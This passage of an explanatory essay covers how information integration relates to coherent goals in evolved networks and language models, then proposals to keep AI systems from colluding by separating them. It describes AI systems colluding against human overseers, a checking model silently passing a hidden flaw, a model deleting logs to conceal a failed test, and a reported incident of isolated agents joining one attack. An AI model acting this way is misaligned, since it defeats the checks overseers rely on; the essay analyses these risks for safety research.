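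Suppose two units each hold a 0 or a 1 at random, and they swap values at every step. The pair's current state determines its next state, so it carries 2 bits of information about what comes next. But a unit's own value reveals nothing about its next value, which comes from the other unit. The integrated information is therefore 2 bits. If each unit keeps its own value instead, the pair still carries 2 bits from one step to the next, but each unit accounts for 1 of them without depending on its connection to the other, so the integrated information is zero.

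A network can contain a tightly linked group alongside units that do nothing, so Edlund and colleagues looked for the group of units with the highest value. Across the 64 runs, this value and the final controller's performance had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the runs ranked in the same order on both. The best controller stored the door signal in one of its four internal units and combined that memory with input from its other sensors. It reached 88 percent of the maximum score, compared with 93 percent for a controller the researchers wrote by hand.

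### How much integration a task needs

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 new runs, and the correlation fell to 0.79. Within individual runs, it averaged 0.69 and varied widely. A much clearer pattern was that no controller reached a given level of performance without a minimum amount of integrated information, and this minimum rose with performance. Above the minimum, controllers with very different amounts did equally well. A near-optimal controller designed by hand had 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its score.

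So the maze requires some integration, but integration beyond the minimum brings no further benefit. The extra integration also carried no penalty for the animats, whereas Joshi and colleagues point out that real organisms have to use energy for additional processing.

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments*, found that how much integration is necessary depends on the task. Their animats played a game in which they had to catch or avoid falling blocks according to size. Each animat had two sensors with a gap between them, four internal units and two units for moving left and right. A block 3 units wide covers both sensors at once, so the animat can tell it from a block 1 unit wide with one sensor reading. To tell blocks 3 or 6 units wide from blocks 4 or 5 units wide, the animat must combine what it sensed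 over at least three steps.

| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Best score without integration | Best score overall | Average correlation of integration with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 96.1% | 100% | 0.27 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 89.8% | 97.7% | 0.50 |

In the easiest game, 13 of the 50 runs ended with a perfect controller, and seven of these had no integrated information. One of the seven had been integrated earlier, and its score jumped when it lost that integration. In the hardest game, every controller that scored above 90 percent was integrated. Integration also rose in the easiest game when Albantakis and colleagues disabled one sensor, which made the animats rely more on memory.

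Demands from other agents may have a similar effect. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, a later study of animats that evolved in groups, found lower integration when an animat's score did not depend on how it interacted with the others.

These networks were tiny, and integration lets a small network use the same units for several purposes. Albantakis and colleagues note that a network without integration could solve any of these tasks given enough units and time. A system with billions of units may have room for separate circuits, so greater size could reduce the pressure to integrate even as harder tasks increase it.

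### Modules that appear when connections have a cost

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) gave evolving networks a different problem. Each network received a pattern on an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to indicate whether both sides contained an object. Its score was the share of the 256 possible patterns that it classified correctly.

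In half of the runs, only this score affected which networks reproduced. In the other half, selection also penalised networks for their connections, but only a quarter of the time. The penalty for each connection was the square of its length, so a connection four units long was penalised 16 times as much as a connection one unit long. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a number called Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules (densely connected clusters) minus the share expected by chance. In a network with 20 connections and two equal modules, about 10 connections would fall inside modules by chance. If 18 do, Q is (18 − 10)/20, or 0.4.

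Networks evolved with a penalty on connections had a median modularity (Q) of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for networks evolved without one. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56 percent of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The penalised networks also performed better, with a median score of 100 percent compared with 98 percent for the others.

To test how quickly the networks could adapt, Clune and colleagues took perfect networks from both groups and switched the task from detecting whether there were objects on both sides to detecting whether there was an object on either side. Networks that had evolved with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. For the reverse switch, the figures were 12 and about 223. A modular network can keep its two detectors and change only how it combines their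 outputs. In a non-modular network, a mutation that improves one detector may damage the other.

Selecting for performance alone did not produce modules because networks with almost any structure can perform perfectly. Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at every combination of modularity and connection cost, and found both modular and non-modular networks that performed perfectly. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, so penalizing connections pushed evolution toward modularity. The penalty also increased modularity, though by less, on a problem that doesn't divide into two halves. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that penalizing connections also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which helped them adapt independently of modularity.

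### Why both results can hold

The retina problem needs very little communication between the two sides, because each module can work out whether its side contains an object and pass on a single yes or no. In the maze, the controller has to combine a memory of the last door with what its sensors detect now. Selection kept the connections that each task needed. It removed other connections only when they were penalized, and the maze experiments included no such penalty.

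Q counts connections, while integrated information measures how much the units' states depend on each other over time. Albantakis and colleagues used a later version of integrated information, which is zero for any network whose signals travel in only one direction. All of Clune's networks were of this kind, so even those with a low Q would have zero integrated information.

Albantakis and colleagues expect integrated networks to adapt well to new conditions, because they found many more working variants of these networks. In the easiest block game, the perfect controllers with integration showed 332 patterns of behaviour, compared with 44 for those without it. But Albantakis's group did not test the networks in changed conditions. Clune's group did, and found that modular networks adapted much faster, though the new problem was made from the same two halves as the old one.

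For AI systems, these results suggest that gains in capability remove only the barriers that block information a task needs. Other barriers may remain, or even appear, if communication uses a lot of resources, as it does for teams of language models that use tokens for every message. Levin explains limits on sharing differently, arguing that cells that share too much become too alike to specialise.

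### Whether larger models' preferences fit one ranking

Researchers can compare language models of different sizes, much as they can compare successive generations of an evolved network. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as language models become more capable, their stated preferences fit a utility function better. The method is to ask a model to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then test whether one consistent set of numbers can account for the choices.

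If a model prefers a new library to a new park, the park to a new museum, and the museum to the library, its preferences form a cycle and no utility function fits them. A model that answered at random would avoid a cycle among three outcomes three quarters of the time. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and random answers would form a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts, so a good fit across many outcomes is very unlikely to be due to chance.

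It is less clear what a good fit reveals about a model's goals. *Utility Engineering* presents the question as whether models are "merely parroting opinions" or have coherent values of their own. Consistency can't settle this, because a model could repeat one consistent set of opinions from its training data. A model that always picked the alphabetically first outcome would also fit a utility function perfectly, but rewording the outcomes would change its choices and reveal the rule.

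The preferences a model states in a survey may also differ from the choices it makes when it has tools and a long task to complete, much as the spouses in Ashraf's experiment chose differently depending on who would see the decision. And a test that always requires an answer can hide gaps in a ranking. John and David's pizza committee has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, but such a test would make it name one.

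So the finding is evidence that larger models give more consistent answers about what they prefer. It would be stronger evidence of coherent goals if the same numbers also predicted what the models did.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model with a stable wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how often this happens by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

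error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

One version of the calculation treats each answer as a list of probabilities. Suppose a question has two options and the first is correct. The correct answer is then (1, 0) and the wrong one is (0, 1). If a model is right four times in five, its average answer is (0.8, 0.2), and the squared bias is

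(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08

A correct answer lies at a squared distance of 0.08 from the average, and a wrong one at 1.28. The variance is therefore

0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32

and the error-incoherence is 0.32/0.40, or 0.8.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 1.28 + 0.72 = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right 1 time in 5 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
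| Right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right 4 times in 5 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In this example, the error-incoherence equals the share of correct answers, so a model that gets better at a single question becomes more incoherent by this measure until it stops making mistakes. Comparisons between a weak model and a strong one therefore need caution, because a higher figure may only mean that the strong model is right more often.

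Two models can be equally accurate over several questions and still differ in error-incoherence. Suppose one model is always right on one question and always wrong on another, while a second model is right half the time on each. Both are 50 percent accurate, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has 0.5.

### What happens with size, difficulty and longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025 and since surpassed. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. Their main results use a different formula to separate bias from variance than the example does, but they found similar patterns with the example's formula.

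The most consistent result is that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question at the median length of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were considerably more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. The researchers found the same in software repairs when they compared attempts with more and fewer actions. Neither difficulty nor accuracy can easily account for these differences. But longer reasoning need not be the cause, because a model might reason for longer in the attempts where it is already unsure.

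Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), made fewer errors on all kinds of general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

The result for easy questions might partly reflect mistakes in the answer key. Hägele and colleagues assume the key is always correct. Where it is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears consistently biased. As larger models stop making random mistakes on easy questions, such cases would make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

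Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then had to continue from its own previous steps. As the networks got larger, they got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. The test is clean because the objective is known, but imitating a search on a simple surface is very different from planning in the world.

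In a survey from the same work, one group rated the intelligence of various AI models, animals, people and organisations, and a different group rated their coherence. Those rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. This is evidence about impressions, and observers may see more that looks inconsistent in an intelligent person because that person does more things.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their measurements support this only in part, because they concern outcomes rather than goals. A model trying to conceal a failed test might delete the log in one run and rewrite it in another, so its outcomes would vary even though its goal was the same. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what developers wanted.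 They acknowledge that if developers train a capable model on the wrong objective, consistent errors from that objective could come to dominate.

This is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can give the same short answer each time someone asks what it prefers and still go wrong in different ways over a long task. Similarly, a person may always say they want to save money but run out of it for a different reason each month.

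### Pooling separate attempts

Each attempt at a question draws only on its own reasoning. Averaging the attempts is therefore a simple form of information integration, and it makes the combined answers more consistent. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini on the science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

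If the model that is right four times in five pools its answers in groups of four, its variance falls from 0.32 to 0.08, and its error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A model that is right only once in five gains much less. Its variance also falls to 0.08, but its squared bias remains 1.28, so its error-incoherence falls from 0.2 to about 0.06 and it becomes more consistently wrong. In the same way, copies of a model with the same bad goal would pursue it more coherently if they shared information.

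Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the extra budget lets models notice mistakes and backtrack. The reduction was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts, so more capable models will not necessarily become consistent just by thinking for longer.

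### A shared workspace inside a model

The comparisons so far don't examine how information moves inside a language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. In that theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and separate, but a small part enters a shared space that many other processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture without her knowledge, while she can describe and reason about a plan for where to go shopping.

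Gurnee and colleagues looked for the workspace with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how patterns of activity inside the model affect its eventual output, averaged over many contexts. For example, if strengthening a pattern makes the word "spider" more likely later across many texts, the lens associates the pattern with spiders.

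The patterns the lens picks out make up the proposed workspace. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say it lies in a band of the model's middle layers. They discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and their questions led to some changes, so the commentary is not an entirely independent check.

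If the finding is right, a language model has both a shared state and internal barriers. Concepts in this shared workspace are available for reports and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays outside it. Clune's modular networks have a similar arrangement on a tiny scale, with each side doing its own work and passing on only a result. A capable system may need a good shared channel but not need to send everything through it.

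The workspace may also make a model easier to oversee. Separate models that exchange internal state can bypass the text that people read, but the Jacobian lens translates some internal state into words. An overseer using the lens would still miss any harmful influence that never entered the workspace.

### Where integration and goals have yet to meet

None of these studies shows that integration causes coherent goals. In the evolutionary experiments, the researchers chose a single score for the whole network to maximise. The units had no goals of their own, so there was no conflict for better communication to resolve. A controller with separate modules was directed at solving the maze or the retina problem just as fully as an integrated one.

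*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* compare how consistently language models choose or fail, but they can't isolate the effect of information sharing, because a more capable model differs from a weaker one in many other ways. The Jacobian lens detects which concepts a model is ready to put into words, but a model can be ready to mention an outcome without favouring it.

Researchers could connect the two by training networks whose modules receive different rewards and varying only the width of the channel between them. Networks with a wider channel would probably perform better, so the others would need extra training until both groups scored equally on ordinary tasks. If the wider-channel networks' choices then fitted a single ranking more closely, that would be the first direct evidence that sharing information unifies goals. The modules might instead coordinate better while each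 still acted to increase its own reward, as the cartel members did.

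## Proposals to keep AI systems from acting as one by separating them

Developers can build a system from separate AI models and decide what passes between them, instead of waiting to see which internal barriers survive training. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and again in 2022 that people could then use AI models far more capable than themselves without trusting any one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that any group of sufficiently intelligent systems can probably behave as a single agent, even if people have set them against each other.

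### Conditions that make collusion harder

Suppose an AI model designs a city's new power grid, and no human engineer understands the design well enough to check it. The city could ask a second model to look for flaws. The usual objection is that the second model might collude with the first and pass a dangerous design because it also stands to gain. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, replies that how easy it is to collude depends on conditions that designers can choose.

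| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Training and objectives | Similar | Different, sometimes opposed |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Only through a few fixed channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once and mostly unseen |
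| Knowledge of these conditions | Common to all | Not shared |

Several of these conditions would remove what held the cartels together. The lysine producers were few, exchanged regular reports and could punish any producer that sold more than its agreed share. A model that answers one question, keeps no memory of it and is never shown the others' answers can't punish or reward them for those answers.

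Adding checkers helps only if they differ. Suppose each checker would keep quiet about a flaw 90 percent of the time. Twenty independent checkers would all keep quiet only about 12 percent of the time, and a single objection could expose the flaw. Twenty copies that always react alike would all keep quiet 90 percent of the time, so they would be no better than one. Even varied checkers help only if people can recognise a correct objection.

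A plan among agents to approve a bad design can fail if one of them refuses, but an attack may succeed even if many agents take no part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages during a test in July, and that about 700 of them had joined in one attack.

Drexler thinks good engineers would choose most of his conditions anyway, because competing models propose better answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a model that doesn't change between questions gives more stable results. For large projects, he would have some models propose plans and people choose among those plans with advice from competing models. Specialised agents would then carry out the steps while other systems checked budgets and legal requirements. He recalls that Marvin Minsky, who had warned about direct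 connections between the mind's agencies, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements of capable models can avoid collusion, so an example of two models that collude doesn't refute him. In an online discussion, he denied that the argument assumes limited intelligence. He was answering the objection that dividing a system into narrow services either loses what makes it intelligent or leaves one service intelligent enough to be dangerous. The second possibility does limit his proposal, because a model that can do serious harm alone doesn't need to collude.

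### A deal between systems with different goals

Yudkowsky imagines an AI model that designs molecular machines for people but secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The model that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. Without knowing this, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a harmful design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve the design.

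Yudkowsky thinks people can't join a deal among superintelligent systems because they can't reason reliably about such a system's code. He thinks models of human-level intelligence couldn't reason reliably about it either. He therefore expects that twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

The two models don't need similar goals or any goodwill. Each needs to predict what the other will do, though Yudkowsky allows that they may have only probabilities for what the other's code contains. He also describes a version without such commitments, in which the designer hides the code for a new AI system in its plans, and the checker can see that this system would divide the universe between the two models.

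Each model's goal would still be to make only its own product, but people would face something very like a single agent whose goal is to split the universe between staples and paperclips.

### Programs that cooperate with their copies

The theory behind this argument begins with the prisoner's dilemma, the game used earlier to model two cells that can each help the other or not. Suppose a player has the following payoffs.

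| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered games in which each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and the programs can read each other before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

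If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, a situation game theorists call a program equilibrium. It makes cooperation stable even though the players meet only once and cannot punish a cheat later.

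Both cooperation and defection can be equilibria. If both players submit programs that always defect, each gets 1, and neither can do better by switching alone.

### Programs that look for proof

Matching texts is a fragile basis for cooperation, because if one player adds a blank line, two programs that do exactly the same thing will defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) studied a more tolerant program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

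Two FairBots might both find a proof and cooperate, or both fail to find one and defect. Which of these happens follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then runs as follows.

1. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates.
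2. Each will then cooperate, so S will be true.
3. These two steps follow from the programs' code, so the system can prove that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
5. Both FairBots therefore find a proof, and both cooperate.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms. As long as FairBot's axioms prove nothing false, it never ends up with 0, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate.

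FairBot gets only 2 points against a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot gets 2 points against itself and against FairBot, and 3 against a program that always cooperates.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look only for proofs up to a certain length. One of them cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates and scores 0 if the limit is ten characters, because no proof is that short. If the limit is a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

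Two copies of this program defect against each other if their limit is high enough, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". The copies get only 1 each, although each can read all of the other's code. Full access to each other's code can therefore lead to either cooperation or conflict, depending on how the programs use it.

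### Whether AI models could verify a deal

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup, followed by the extremely long computations it might require.

In Tennenholtz's game, the computer that compares the programs also runs them, so the code it compares is the code that runs. An AI model that receives another model's code has no such guarantee, because the code might be an old version or a forgery. Suppose the code is genuine with probability p, and that a forgery conceals a program that defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p, while refusing gives a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better only if p is above 1/2.

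The stakes may be higher than in the standard game. If people shut down any model caught helping with a harmful plan, the payoff for trusting a forgery might be −8 instead of 0. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only if p were above 0.9. The devices for conditional disclosure that could have kept two countries out of a war need the same kind of assurance. Developers usually control the computers their models run on, so they can make such assurance hard to get. They would lose this advantage if the models controlled the computers.

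Neural networks are also hard to interpret, even for other networks. Although the program that runs a language model is fairly short, the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers learned in training. A computer can easily check whether two sets of these numbers are identical, but nobody has a practical way to prove what a large model will do in every situation.

The programs that Critch and colleagues describe look for proofs by going through strings of characters in alphabetical order. Trying every possible proof this way would be hopeless, because with 100 characters there are 10^100 strings of only 50 characters. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for cleverer searches too. But they are unsure whether existing logic is enough to produce time-limited versions of all the programs in the 2014 paper, whereas Barasz and colleagues thought it was.

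Copies of one model can recognise each other far more easily than different models can prove anything about each other. Drexler's advice to train the models differently therefore removes the easier way for them to reach a deal.

Very capable models might not need proofs, because one model could simulate another and see what it does. If both try this, the simulations nest without end unless each program occasionally cooperates without simulating anything. Critch and colleagues mention Caspar Oesterheld's argument that mutual simulation needs less computation than proofs. They also cite work in which partial transparency creates more opportunities for cooperation, although that work assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge.

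A model can simulate another only if it has access to the other's weights, or a good enough substitute for them. Keeping each model's weights secret from the others would make it harder for models to simulate each other or prove things about each other. They could still make a deal based on good guesses about each other.

### Too many possible bargains

Perfect verification wouldn't determine the terms of a deal. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. That minimum is 1 in this game.

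Suppose Ann's program always cooperates and Bob's cooperates three times in four. Ann's average payoff is 1.5 and Bob's is 2.25. Both get more than 1, so a pair of programs that punish any departure from this arrangement is an equilibrium. The same is true with the roles reversed, which favours Ann.

If each player submits a program that accepts only the arrangement that favours its owner, the programs' texts don't match, so both defect and Ann and Bob get 1 each. According to Barasz and colleagues, in more complicated games programs like FairBot turn the original problem into one of coordination or bargaining, but the theory doesn't explain how to solve it.

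Yudkowsky's two models have an obvious compromise, which is to take half the universe each. But if one of them could probably succeed alone, it might demand more than half. With more than two parties, even a simple division can be unstable. Barasz and colleagues give the example of three agents that must divide a prize and lose it if no majority agrees.

Suppose the first two agents plan to take half each. The third can offer the first 60 percent and keep 40. The second, now left with nothing, can offer the third agent half, and so on. Whatever the division, some majority could do better with a different one, and reading each other's code doesn't give the agents a stopping point.

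This supports Drexler's preference for using many systems. But agents that bargain badly may still collude, because they only have to accept some division of the gains that each prefers to what it would get from people. Systems with much to gain from working together have a strong reason to find one.

### Copies that need no channel

Two copies of a model may not need to exchange any code to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues quote an argument by J. V. Howard in which a player in a prisoner's dilemma reasons that the other player is equally rational and in the same position. The player concludes that they will both make the same choice, just as two good students working on the same sum will get the same answer. Each will then receive 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect, so each should cooperate.

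Many decision theorists reject this argument. They say the other player's choice doesn't depend on anything this player does now, and defecting adds 1 whatever that choice is. The economist Ken Binmore dismissed cooperation in this game as irrational. The argument is stronger for exact copies that receive the same input and use no randomness, because they can't choose differently from each other. In practice, copies usually have different contexts, and developers often add some randomness to the copies' answers.

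A comment on *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* compares such models to two suspects who invent an alibi. After agreeing to say they were at a café, they may know each other well enough to give matching answers about what they ate. If they know each other even better, each can guess which alibi the other will choose without agreeing on anything beforehand.

*ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* argues that copies are now the norm, contrary to what Drexler's earlier writing suggested. All copies of ChatGPT are identical, and each upgrade gives them the same new knowledge. Their values, if they have any, are also the same, although different prompts might change this. Anthropic's experiment with rival programmers suggests that prompts matter a great deal, since instances of the same model sabotaged each other when their instructions conflicted.

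Copies that can't communicate can coordinate only on plans that each could work out from what they all know. In Anthropic's game project, many agents independently gave their code branch the same name, but two agents picked at random would both have chosen that name only about 35 percent of the time. The agents weren't trying to match, though, and might have matched more often if they had been.

If one separated copy discovers that today's human reviewer is careless, it can't tell the others. But copies may need very little new information to collude when one checks another's design. The checking copy could ask itself how it would have hidden a flaw, find that flaw and say nothing. Copies are therefore least useful as independent checks when they review designs, which is the job Drexler wants several models for.

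### What would keep the barriers in place

Separation makes AI systems safer only if developers keep the barriers even when removing them would be profitable. Teams of language models often do better when they share context, and using copies of one model is usually cheaper than using several different models, because training a large model is expensive and copying it costs very little. A company that split one training budget equally among ten different models could spend only a tenth as much on each.

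A competitor that put everything into one integrated system might therefore get ahead. Drexler accepts that people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious, so being able to build a safe system is not enough. He proposes using capable AI models to develop defences against dangerous systems others might build.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep some barriers between agents. If an attacker takes over one agent, barriers limit what the attacker can read or change. A hospital doesn't want its patients' records to reach an agent that works for someone else. Specialised agents may work better without irrelevant material, and Cognition's code reviewer works best when it hasn't seen the programmer's context.

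Barriers put up for other reasons, such as privacy, don't always prevent collusion. A hospital's agent and an insurer's agent might be kept from seeing each other's files to protect patients' privacy. If both agents are copies of one model, they may already know enough about each other to coordinate.

Companies guard their models' weights against theft, which also creates a useful barrier by making it harder for a competitor's model to study or simulate them. Companies have less commercial reason to use separately trained models, because they must pay for a second model that may do much the same work as the first. A second model is most likely to be worth buying where shared mistakes are expensive. For example, a bank might buy one from another company after several copies of its first model had all approved the same fraudulent payment.
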